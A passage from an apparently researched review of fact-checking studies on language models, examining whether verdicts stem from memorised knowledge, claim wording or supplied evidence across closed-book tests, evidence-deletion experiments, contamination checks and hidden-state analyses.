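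An abstention is not a reliable sign that a model lacks knowledge, either. Llama was given the claim that the actor Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. Its answer mentioned a thorough search, which it could not have carried out, and described the claim as possibly an unsubstantiated rumour or false information. It then gave the verdict "Not Enough Evidence". Another model might have answered "refuted" on the same grounds. Bakke and Heggelund cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT 3.5 declined to give a verdict on only 1 to 8 per cent of claims.

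### Why a prompted model is better evidence than a trained one

Researchers use the term "closed-book" for two different experiments. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) applies it to a claim-only classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned on FEVER's claims without evidence. Thorne and Vlachos also trained a claim-only classifier, using RoBERTa. Both models could learn from FEVER's labels which phrases go with which verdict.

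A model that receives only a prompt cannot have learned how FEVER's annotators distributed negations between true and false claims, unless FEVER was in its pre-training data. Its success is therefore harder to attribute to the habits of one group of annotators. Examples in the prompt weaken this argument only slightly, because a handful of examples can convey few patterns. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025), for instance, gave Llama models one worked example for each label.

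Still, k in the table covers anything that helps a model distinguish true claims from false ones, not only knowledge of the fact in question. False claims often sound false, and a model can use that. For example, PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated as false a Facebook post saying that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on land owned by Bill Gates. A model can reject this without knowing anything about McDonald's suppliers if it has a general sense that sweeping claims about a single billionaire are usually wrong. This resembles a claim-only pattern, except that the model learned it from text in pre-training rather than from a labelled dataset.

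Safety training may have a similar effect. Bakke and Heggelund also asked Llama to write passages that support or refute each AVeriTeC claim. The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when asked to support them, but for only 2 when asked to refute them. One refusal concerned the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. A model that avoids endorsing statements on sensitive topics will tend to reject them, and this will often be the correct verdict for claims from a fact-checking site.

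### PolitiFact's ratings

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. In the closed-book condition, the prompt contained the claim and the name of the person or source behind it. Using the most relevant information it had, the model had to choose either one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or "not enough information".

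"False" was the most common rating, with 1,931 of 6,137 claims, so a model that always answered "false" would score 31 per cent. GPT-4o (27 per cent), DeepSeek-V3 (26) and Llama 3.2 90B (24) scored lower than that, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored barely higher, at 32 per cent. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did clearly better, at 42 per cent. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

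These accuracies understate the models' ability. Their macro F1 ranged from 0.14 to 0.38, whereas a model that always answered "false" would get only 0.08, because it would score zero on the other five ratings. Exact ratings are also hard to match, because PolitiFact distinguishes "pants on fire" from "false" by how ridiculous a claim is, not by how untrue. Sahitaj and colleagues merged the two ratings for this reason. A model can correctly identify a claim as untrue and still choose the neighbouring label.

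In other ways, the test may overstate the models' ability. Sixty per cent of the claims have one of the three ratings at the false end of the scale, so a model that tended to rate claims as false would often be right. A claim's source can also hint at its rating. Sahitaj and colleagues removed social-media posts from their own PolitiFact collection because the site had rated most of them false. DeVerna and colleagues kept such posts and gave the models their sources. A model that had learned to associate "viral image" with false ratings could reject these claims without understanding them.

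### Published fact-checks in the training data

PolitiFact's articles are freely available online, so a model may have been pre-trained on the verdicts themselves and stored them without the facts behind them. A stored verdict leads to the same answer as ordinary knowledge when the claim is familiar, but it doesn't help with a new claim about the same subject.

Researchers who let models search the web try to avoid contamination by blocking fact-checking sites. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), which compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without search, excludes results from PolitiFact. Sahitaj and colleagues also excluded snippets that contained words such as "debunk". But filtering search results removes nothing from the model's weights, so the closed-book condition in both studies could still be contaminated.

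Contamination can also affect systems that do use evidence. HerO, for instance, first prompts Llama to write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then searches for text that resembles it. If Llama's training data included the relevant article, the imaginary article may contain the real evidence. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) examines this possibility for FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC.

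DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest that the models had not memorised many of PolitiFact's exact ratings. GPT-4o scored 27 per cent without help, although many of the articles had been online for years. The version with web search scored 77 per cent and linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46 per cent of its answers. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles in the prompt, GPT-4o without web search reached 86 per cent, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could copy it. The average gain from these summaries was a 233 per cent relative rise in macro F1, which Stanford's lay summary, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, wrongly describes as an improvement in accuracy.

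A model that recalls the six precise ratings poorly may still have a vaguer memory of them. It might remember that fact-checkers had debunked a claim but not whether they had called it "false" or "pants on fire". Merging the ratings into true and false would reveal such memories, but it would also make a correct guess more likely.

### Claims from before and after the training cutoff

If closed-book accuracy depends on remembering events or published fact-checks, it should fall for claims from after the training cutoff. *RealFactBench* found such a drop for GPT-4o, but DeVerna and colleagues found that performance was largely stable across the years in which PolitiFact published its fact-checks.

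The stable scores are weaker evidence against memory than they appear. According to Sahitaj and colleagues, the training data of the Llama 3 models they used ended in December 2023, so for Llama 3.2 only the last ten months of DeVerna and colleagues' 18-year archive would be new. Most of the models also scored so low on the old claims that their scores had little room to fall. Sahitaj and colleagues' collection ends on 26 January 2024, less than a month after the cutoff, so it can't be used for this comparison.

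Changes in the mix of true and false claims can hide a loss of knowledge too. A model that rejects whatever it does not recognise will keep high accuracy if most of the new claims are false. Comparing k before and after the cutoff would avoid this problem, because k falls to zero for a model that gives the same answer to every new claim.

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed a dataset around this problem. They plan to update it every month, and the first edition covers 737 news events from November 2025. A language model, o4-mini, wrote 4,392 claims about these events, split roughly equally between real, fake and ambiguous, and Xu and colleagues reviewed them. The models being tested receive background information and the titles of web pages, so this is not strictly a closed-book test. But one condition includes only pages published at least three days before the event, when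 the outcome was usually still unknown.

Xu and colleagues score each verdict in two ways. One score compares it with the final label. The other counts "ambiguous" as the right answer unless the available pages already settle the claim, which they did for only 694 claims. A model that correctly decided those 694 and called everything else ambiguous would match about 49 per cent of the final labels, because another 1,473 claims have "ambiguous" as their final label.

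GPT-5.2 scored 48 per cent on the final labels, which is not evidence of hidden knowledge. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 56 per cent, about 285 claims more than the cautious strategy would get right. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because guessing "real" or "fake" at random for all the unsettled claims would gain about 1,110 correct answers and lose 1,473. gpt-oss-120b also could not have learned about the events in training, because OpenAI released it months before they took place.

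The remaining possible sources are general background knowledge and the wording of the claims. Wording is plausible because of how Xu and colleagues instructed o4-mini to write the claims. They told it to assert private motives or add small unrecorded details in ambiguous claims, and to invent numbers or quotations in fake ones. One ambiguous claim was that China delayed a spacecraft's docking to coincide with prime-time television news. A model could learn to recognise this style from ordinary training text. Xu and colleagues attribute high scores without evidence to stored information, prior biases and guesses based on how plausible a claim sounds. A claim-only classifier trained on an earlier month's edition would show how much the wording reveals about the verdict.

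### Swapped names, altered facts and obscure subjects

Xu and colleagues also contaminated Qwen3-30B on purpose by fine-tuning it on a mixture of general instructions and LiveFact's own claims, evidence and answers. Its accuracy with the full evidence rose from 77.0 to 99.9 per cent. When they replaced the names in the claims and evidence with fictional ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", the contaminated model scored 84.8 per cent.

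The 15-point fall shows that swapping names can expose memorised answers. But after the swap, the model still scored about eight points more than the clean model had on the original claims. It may have recognised claims from the rest of their wording, or the extra training may have taught it how LiveFact's three kinds of claim differ in style. A smaller fall after a name swap would therefore not prove that a model is uncontaminated. Xu and colleagues' contamination score, which multiplies the loss in accuracy by the share of verdicts that changed, can also miss contamination because it is zero whenever the swap corrects as many verdicts as it spoils.

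Small edits to the facts would test knowledge more specifically. An experimenter could ask a model, without evidence, whether Tim Roth is English and then whether he is American, and give credit only if both answers are right. Aarnes and Setty's altered numbers would also work. Testing the same pairs without the evidence would show how many of the correct answers the models could have given from memory.

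For published fact-checks, reversing the claim is more revealing. If a model rejects the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it should accept the claim that 5G does not cause COVID-19. A model that has only learned to associate the topic with the verdict "false" might reject both.

The remaining check compares well-known subjects with obscure ones, on which models are predicted to do worse. Neither Bernardelle and colleagues nor DeVerna and colleagues divide their results this way, so the prediction is largely untested for closed-book verdicts. The only hint in Lee and colleagues' study is a counterexample. BERT correctly named Sarawak, a Malaysian state, as the place whose capital is Kuching.

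Comparing claims about famous and obscure subjects would require matched claims. Journalists tend to check different things about presidents than about local councillors, and FEVER's annotators wrote about popular Wikipedia pages. If an experimenter only sorted existing claims by how famous their subjects were, differences in wording, difficulty and the share of false claims could produce a gap that had nothing to do with memory.

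### Memory on its own and memory beside evidence

Some studies test a model on the same claims with and without evidence and attribute its score without evidence to memory. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) did this with *FactKG* (2023), a dataset of about 108,000 claims. The evidence for these claims comes from DBpedia, a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. On 300 test claims, adding this evidence raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 12.67 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 9.33.

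The term "memorization" assumes that the models relied on stored knowledge, but plausible wording could also have helped them, and a closed-book test can't separate the two. Some of the gain with evidence may come from step-by-step reasoning, which only the prompts with evidence asked for. A net gain of 38 claims could mean that the evidence corrected 38 verdicts and made none wrong, or that it corrected 68 and made 30 wrong.

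On FEVEROUS, Qwen3 32B scored 64 per cent from memory and 82 per cent with gold evidence, so it got at least 46 per cent of the claims right both times. As with RoBERTa on FEVER, accuracy alone does not show whether the model used the evidence for those claims.

Models can also abstain far less often when they have evidence to read. Llama abstained on 47 per cent of the AVeriTeC claims when Bakke and Heggelund gave it no evidence. HerO, which used Llama models of the same size but with retrieved evidence and different prompts, abstained on 2.4 per cent. A closed-book test therefore cannot predict what a model will do with evidence that is on topic but incomplete. A model that has stored the year Pink Floyd formed might still answer NEI when the evidence omits the date, and one that has not stored it might still give a verdict. To find out, an experimenter has to delete the date from the evidence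 and compare the new verdict with the one the model gives from memory.

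## Removing evidence from large language models

Deng and colleagues ran the deletion half of this test on prompted models and let each model determine what to delete. In their Fact-Ablated Evaluation, the model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and is told to verify the claim strictly against them. It returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The experimenters delete those sentences and ask about the claim again. They do this four times, by which point accuracy has largely stopped falling.

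Deng and colleagues test only claims labelled supported or refuted. Once the decisive sentences are deleted, the correct verdict is "not enough information" (NEI), but they still score the model's answers against the original label. A model that always gives the correct verdict after a deletion would therefore have an accuracy of zero.

### From three measures to accuracies

Let a₀ be the accuracy with the full text and aᵣ the accuracy after r rounds of deletion. The procedure has three measures:

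Immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

End-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀

Ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

A model that abstains after the first deletion and continues to abstain scores 100 per cent on all three. The name "end-state retention" is confusing, because a high score means the model retained little of its accuracy. Ideal offset uses plain accuracies instead of ratios, so it favours models that were often wrong to begin with. On ClimateFEVER, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, has a better ideal offset than GPT-4o-mini (94.1 against 92.8 per cent), although GPT-4o-mini lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy after the first deletion. Gemini started from an accuracy of only 48.6 per cent, compared with 65.5 for GPT-4o-mini, so it had less accuracy to lose.

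Accuracy after deletion is easier to interpret and can be calculated from the published measures. GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 87.2 per cent on FEVER and an immediate sensitivity of 54.9 per cent, so its accuracy after one deletion was 0.872 × (1 − 0.549), or about 39 per cent. The table gives results in per cent for four models without extra training. Check-COVID is a dataset of claims about COVID-19.

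| Model | FEVER, full text | FEVER, after one deletion | FEVER, after four | SciFact, after four | ClimateFEVER, after four | Check-COVID, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 47 | 27 | 6 | 19 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2 | 27 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

### Memory or remaining text

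For most of the models, the accuracies do not support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that current models rely more on their parametric knowledge than on the evidence. On all four datasets, every model in the table except Llama lost more than half of its accuracy after the first deletion. After four deletions, Gemini and Qwen almost never gave the original verdict, and even Llama kept only about a third of its accuracy on FEVER.

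Gemini's accuracy on FEVER was near 20 per cent after the first deletion but fell to 1 per cent in later rounds. The wording of the claims and the model's stored facts stayed the same between rounds, so nearly all the verdicts it still got right after the first deletion must have depended on text that was removed later.

Some of that text was probably real evidence that the model had not cited, such as the film credits further down an actor's page. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can legitimately keep a correct verdict when evidence is redundant or annotation is incomplete.

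The procedure can also fail to delete anything. Deng and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a verdict without citing a sentence, or cited a sentence number that did not exist. In either case, the model reads the same text again in the next round. In the first round, Llama gave the correct verdict for 6.8 per cent of the FEVER claims without citing any gold sentence. The gold evidence for those claims remained in the text after the first deletion, which could account for up to seven of Llama's 47 points.

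Llama's 27 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 19 per cent on FEVER after four rounds are harder to attribute to leftover evidence. Both models did much worse on SciFact and Check-COVID by then. Stored knowledge would explain the difference, because FEVER's claims are about popular Wikipedia pages, and a model probably knows more about those than about the findings of individual scientific papers. Leftover evidence could also explain it, because a Wikipedia page may repeat its main facts more often than an abstract does, and an abstract runs out of sentences sooner.

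Guessing is a less likely cause. A model that had never learned to abstain and simply guessed after a deletion would switch to the opposite verdict about as often as it repeated the old one. Deng and colleagues found such reversals in at most 2.98 per cent of cases for any model and dataset, and in only 1 per cent for Llama on FEVER, so something other than chance must have led Llama to its original verdict. The rarity of reversals is also evidence against word overlap as the main cause, at least for refuted claims, because overlap should turn a refuted verdict into a supported one, as happened when BERT judged the claim about *Unison*.

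The remaining possible explanations are leftover evidence, stored facts and the claim's wording, and the procedure has no control that separates them. The experiment did not train these models on FEVER's labels, so any influence of wording probably came from how plausible a claim sounds. Deng and colleagues did give models the claims alone and told them to use general knowledge, but they used those runs to compare neurons and hidden states. Comparing verdicts would also be useful, because if Llama's verdict from memory differed from its verdict after the fourth deletion, stored knowledge could hardly have caused the second one.

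Some of the apparent dependence on evidence may be reluctance to decide. Qwen and Gemini scored best after deletion on ClimateFEVER, but with the full text they were right on only 52 and 49 per cent of the claims. A model that abstains too readily is less accurate with the full text and then looks cautious in every later round. Atanasova and colleagues' results for ALBERT were ambiguous in the same way.

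### Evidence written for other claims

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* avoids one weakness of sentence deletion because it leaves none of the original evidence in place. It replaces the evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims with material written for other claims. The replacements are question-and-answer pairs, like the real evidence, and are chosen by searching for words they share with the claim. The paper excludes material from any claim that shares most of its words with the one being tested, since that claim is probably a paraphrase. The replacement set is the same size as the original, usually eight passages, so a model cannot detect from its length that the real evidence is missing. The prompt tells the model not to fill gaps from memory.

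The experimenters tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters (9B and 27B), each as a single judge and in a procedure called a Tribunal. Two model calls in the Tribunal propose quotations for or against the claim, and a third, the auditor, decides what each quotation establishes without being told which side the quotation is meant to support. A program then derives the verdict, or abstains if the auditor has accepted nothing.

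| Procedure | Claims decided, of 300 | Refuted | Supported | Matching the reference verdict | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 | 32 | 11 | 27 (63%) | 15 |
| 27B judge | 21 | 14 | 7 | 17 (81%) | 7 |
| Tribunal, all 9B | 38 | 25 | 13 | 28 (74%) | 13 |
| Tribunal, 9B with 27B auditor | 25 | 18 | 7 | 19 (76%) | 9 |

All four procedures returned "refuted" at least about twice as often as "supported". Most claims in AVeriTeC are false, so a preference for "refuted" would produce many correct verdicts on the full dataset. To prevent this, the experimenters chose 105 refuted claims, 105 supported ones, 45 labelled NEI and 45 with conflicting evidence. If the claims that a model decided were a random sample of these, a verdict of either "refuted" or "supported" would match the reference 35 per cent of the time. Even a strong preference for one of them would not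 raise the share of matches above this rate, which is the one used in the last column of the table.

The claims that the models decided may not be a random selection, though. If the 9B model abstained unless a claim sounded false, the 43 claims it decided would include a larger share of false ones, and always answering "refuted" would do well on them. For that answer to match the reference 27 times, 63 per cent of the decided claims would have to be refuted, compared with 35 per cent in the full sample. To select these claims, the model would still need some information about which claims are false, perhaps from their wording.

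The published totals do not include how many of the 27 matches were refuted claims. With the individual results, an experimenter could shuffle the model's verdicts among the 43 claims and count the matches again. Shuffling preserves the model's choice of claims and its preference for "refuted", so matches beyond the shuffled average would show that the model could tell true claims from false ones among those it chose.

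Stored knowledge is a likely source of such information, especially for these claims, which come from AVeriTeC's public training data. That data was published in 2023, so a 2026 model may have seen the claims with their labels. But the passages may also have helped. They covered related topics, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cautions that some may be relevant to the claim even though they were written for another one.

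A model can also misread an irrelevant passage. The packet for the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" included a passage about a prank website, React 365, that was the source of a statement in an unrelated news story. The Tribunal that used the 9B model throughout took the website to be the source of the vegan claim and called the claim refuted. The single judges abstained on the same packet. The shared number 365 seems to explain the Tribunal's verdict better than a stored fact about vegans does.

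The judges repeated few of their verdicts once the evidence was removed. The 9B judge decided 203 claims with the real evidence and repeated 33 of those verdicts (16 per cent) without it. The 27B judge repeated 17 of 146 (12 per cent). In Deng and colleagues' test on FEVER, the models in the table kept between 25 and 56 per cent of their accuracy after one deletion. The two measures differ because the first counts all decided verdicts and the second counts only correct ones. The newer models, the stricter prompt and the complete replacement of the evidence could each have contributed to the judges' lower figures.

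### Random premises

Neither of these experiments recorded whether the model would have called each claim true without the evidence. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, recorded this for natural language inference. They tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, all from 2022 or 2023. Most of their examples came from a dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis each state a relation between the same two things. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas.

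McKenna and colleagues replaced the relation in each premise with a random one that could still apply to the same two things. For example, one new premise was "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not imply the hypothesis that he is a politician. They also had each model classify the hypothesis alone as true, false or unknown. If a model did not use its stored knowledge, this classification should be unrelated to whether it predicts that the random premise implies the hypothesis.

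When a model had called a hypothesis true, it was about twice as likely to claim that a random premise implied it (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). LLaMA and PaLM had no training beyond pre-training, so instruction tuning cannot have caused the effect in those two.

McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6 per cent happened to imply the hypothesis. They could not decide on another 3.8 per cent. If these cases were spread evenly, they would add about the same amount to both rates and bring the ratio closer to one, so the real effect would be larger than the published one. They could exaggerate the effect only if they were concentrated among the hypotheses that the models called true.

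A model might also call a hypothesis true because it sounds plausible, so the wording could explain the result as well as memory could. McKenna and colleagues addressed this by replacing the names with labels such as "location X" and "food Y". This keeps the wording of the relation but prevents the model from using a stored fact about a particular place. With labels, the models accepted random premises less often overall, which suggests that the names contributed to the errors.

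Labels are unfamiliar input, as Pratapa and colleagues' markers were, so McKenna and colleagues also replaced the original names with other real ones. This time they left the premise's relation unchanged. The correct answers stay the same, because "exports tons of rice" implies "exports rice" for any country. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 per cent of the valid implications with the original names, 75.7 per cent with labels, 66.5 per cent with random rare names and 55.3 per cent with random common ones. LLaMA and PaLM also did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues infer that the more text about something a model was trained on, the less able it is to draw new inferences about it.

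This fits the prediction that stored facts interfere less when the subject is obscure. The test is indirect, however, because the substitutions could create absurd statements, such as Helsinki exporting tons of Granny Smith apples. A model may reject that statement because it has stored information about Helsinki, or because the statement would be odd for any city.

The same experiments revealed a pattern in wording that a claim-only classifier would miss. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often implies a general one, as "sprint" implies "run". A model can therefore guess that an implication holds whenever the premise uses the rarer expression. When premises were random and labels replaced names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an implication if it fitted this pattern. The effect was weaker with the original names. Hiding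 names can thus block stored facts but also make a model rely more on wording, which complicates experiments that use masking to measure the effect of memory.

Overall scores can hide how much these habits matter. McKenna and colleagues split the original examples by whether the model's opinion of the hypothesis matched the correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when the two matched and 10.8 when they did not. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

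McKenna and colleagues report that GPT-4 made the same kind of error, but their ratios describe models that are now several years old. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes a similar test, which replaces the evidence given to models from 2026. Researchers could calculate the same ratio for these models by first asking them about each claim without any passages.

### Text that supplies half of an answer

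Evidence and stored knowledge can also work together. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in question answering. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is correct. For instance, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

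To apply the definition to whole datasets, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each context as sufficient or insufficient. It agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 deliberately difficult examples. The researchers found that leading models of 2024 answered between 35 and 62 per cent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from pre-training. Yet some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without context. Some of these were answers to yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In other cases, the model combined a fact from the text with one it had stored. For example, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed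 the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the role had to come from the model's stored knowledge.

For the Pink Floyd claim, the remaining evidence could likewise identify the band while the model supplied the year from memory. Removing all the evidence could make that verdict disappear, and the model would then seem to have relied on the text alone. Neither an empty evidence field nor the last round of Deng and colleagues' procedure would reveal the use of memory. Gemini's fall from 20 to 1 per cent on FEVER therefore does not rule out that stored facts contributed to the verdicts that survived the first deletion.

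Text on the right topic also makes some models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without any context and on 52 per cent with retrieved text. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent. Some of the extra answers were appropriate, since the text often contained enough information to answer the question. But Joren and colleagues also found that with insufficient context, the models frequently gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

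They want a model to answer whenever the text and its own knowledge are together enough, so they count a correct answer without sufficient context as a success. The same answer is an error under FEVER's standard.

### Verdicts that leak through the evidence

A model can keep its verdict after evidence is removed because the remaining text contains the verdict. This is a particular risk with real-world claims, because much of what people write about a claim appears after a fact-checker has judged it. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) examines the problem in about 3,000 political claims from PolitiFact, paired with evidence from the site. Some of this evidence included the fact-checkers' analysis, the definition of a rating or the rating itself. Removing this material by hand produced a dataset called Politi-Fact-Only, on which the models' macro F1 was on average 11.39 per cent lower than on the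 unfiltered version.

Leaked verdicts can distort an evidence-removal test in both directions. Suppose an experimenter deletes the statistic that refutes a politician's claim but leaves a sentence that calls the claim misleading. A model that reads this sentence will still answer "refuted", as if it remembered the statistic. If the experimenter deletes both, the model may switch to "not enough information" (NEI) and appear to have used the statistic, when it had only copied the verdict from the other sentence.

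Excluding the original fact-check is not enough to prevent this. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that several organisations may check the same claim and that other sites repeat their conclusions. But the broader filters that Sahitaj and colleagues applied to their search results left 667 claims without any evidence.

Such filters can also remove harmless text. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) used web addresses and text patterns to find leaked evidence automatically. For a claim that Cadbury chocolate eggs contained HIV-positive blood, the method flagged a text about infected oranges from Libya. It also flagged articles that complained about fake news in general. A looser filter would avoid some of these errors but leave verdicts in the evidence.

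FEVER largely avoids this problem because annotators invented its claims, and there are no published fact-checks of them, so Deng and colleagues' results on FEVER need a different explanation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* kept AVeriTeC's verdicts and written justifications out of the packets, although an annotator's answer to a question may still hint at a conclusion.

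### Strict prompts and automatic rules

How often a model abstains also depends on how its prompt defines sufficient evidence. The prompt for the two Qwen judges allows a "supported" verdict only if the passages establish the whole claim, but a "refuted" verdict if they contradict any part of it. This may have contributed to the preference for "refuted" when the real evidence was missing, since misreading one passage is enough to produce that verdict.

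The 27B judge applied the rule for supported verdicts literally. One claim named two men who received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. AVeriTeC's annotators and the 9B judge labelled the claim as supported, but the 27B judge answered NEI. Overall, it answered NEI for 59 of the 105 supported claims even with the annotated evidence. General caution therefore partly explains why it decided on only 21 claims without the evidence. In contrast, Joren and colleagues found that larger models tended to answer when the context was insufficient, so size alone does not predict which model will abstain.

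The software around a model can change the verdict too. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors of a fact-checking system that used a 9B model on claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. In the main analysis, the system returned NEI for 34 claims that should have been supported or refuted, although the model had received complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained in 15 of these 33 cases. In the other 18, it reached a decision, but an automatic rule replaced it with NEI.

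One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. According to the evidence, the holiday honours those contributions. The model's written reasoning led to "refuted", but its verdict was "supported". The program changed this verdict to NEI because it found no passage supporting the claim. A test that recorded only the final output would count this as an abstention by the model. To measure how a model responds to missing evidence, an experimenter has to record its verdict before the program applies such rules.

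Small changes to the input can also alter a verdict when no evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* gave its 9B judge the same passages five times in different orders and took the majority verdict. For 8 per cent of the claims, either the majority verdict or the verdict from a single reading was correct, but not both. Deleting a sentence also shifts the sentences around it, so some verdicts may change because of the shift rather than the missing evidence. An experimenter can estimate how many by deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length from the same text and asking again.

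## Evidence from inside the models

If a model's verdict stays the same when the evidence is removed, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the model relied on a stored fact or on the claim's wording. Researchers might be able to tell which from the numbers the model computes on the way to the verdict. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer also contains thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can record and change the hidden states and the neurons' outputs, which are together known as activations.

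### Neurons with and without evidence

Deng and colleagues compared the neurons that were most active under two prompts. One prompt contained a claim, a document and an instruction to verify the claim strictly against the evidence. The other contained only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. For each prompt, they ranked the neurons by activation size on a set of sample claims and kept the top ones that together made up 90 per cent of total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3 per cent.

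Deng and colleagues attribute the overlap to fact-checking behaviour common to both prompts. They interpret the neurons that appeared only with the claim-only prompt as a sign of knowledge from pre-training, which may compete with the evidence. But many neurons probably respond strongly to almost any English text, so the neurons activated by prompts for two unrelated tasks might overlap nearly as much. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether 73.3 per cent is a high overlap. The neurons specific to the claim-only prompt could also reflect its different instruction, its shorter length or the missing document. A strongly activated neuron may also have little effect on the verdict, because later layers may give it little weight.

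### The movement of the hidden state

The second analysis follows the hidden state while the evidence disappears. After each round of deletion, Deng and colleagues recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Let h₀ be this state with the full document, hᵣ the state after r rounds of deletion, and hₖ the state for the claim-only prompt. Their measure, called alignment here, is the cosine of the angle between two differences:

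Alignment in round r = cos(hᵣ − h₀, hₖ − h₀)

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The first difference is the change the deletion caused. The second is the change that would turn the full-document state into the claim-only state. Alignment is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on how far the state moved, so a tiny shift can score as high as a large one.

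Deng and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version they had trained to abstain when evidence is missing. They calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals by resampling the data 2,000 times.

| Dataset | Alignment of the original model | Alignment of the retrained model | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Rises sharply | Nearly flat | Separate by the second round |
| Check-COVID | Rises sharply | Stable | Separate by the second round |
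| SciFact | Rises from 0.427 to 0.456 | Stable at about 0.430 | No separation reported |
| ClimateFEVER | Higher than on the other datasets | Slightly below the original model | Overlap |

The researchers conclude that the original model falls back on its stored knowledge as it loses the evidence. For ClimateFEVER, they suggest that both models relied more on stored knowledge because its evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources instead of a coherent document.

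The models' verdicts do not fit this account well. On SciFact, the original model's accuracy against the old labels fell from about 43 per cent after the first deletion to 6 per cent after the fourth. It abandoned most of its remaining verdicts while, on this account, its state was moving towards the knowledge that would sustain them. A model with no stored fact about a scientific claim might well abstain, but in that case stored knowledge does not explain why verdicts persist. After one deletion on ClimateFEVER, the retrained model gave the old verdict for about 3 per cent of the claims and the original model for 44 per cent, yet their alignment intervals overlapped, so alignment is a poor guide to whether a model keeps its verdict.

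The alignment values are also less impressive than they look, because both differences start from h₀ and so tend to point in similar directions whatever the cause. If the three states were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle with angles of 60 degrees, and the alignment would be 0.5. The values for SciFact are below that, and the rise from 0.427 to 0.456 is a change in angle of less than two degrees.

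Choosing which layer to examine is another difficulty. The final hidden state largely determines the next token, so two prompts that lead to the same answer may have similar final states even if the model reached that answer in different ways. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the final layer in its analysis when that layer merely reflected the coming output.

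### Controls for wording and length

Even if removing the evidence clearly moved a model's internal state towards its claim-only state, this would not show that stored knowledge was the cause. The claim-only prompt contains the claim's wording as well as its names, so a model that called a claim refuted because of the phrase "did not" could show the same movement. Removing evidence sentences also makes the prompt more like the claim-only prompt, which could bring the two states closer together regardless of how the model uses the claim.

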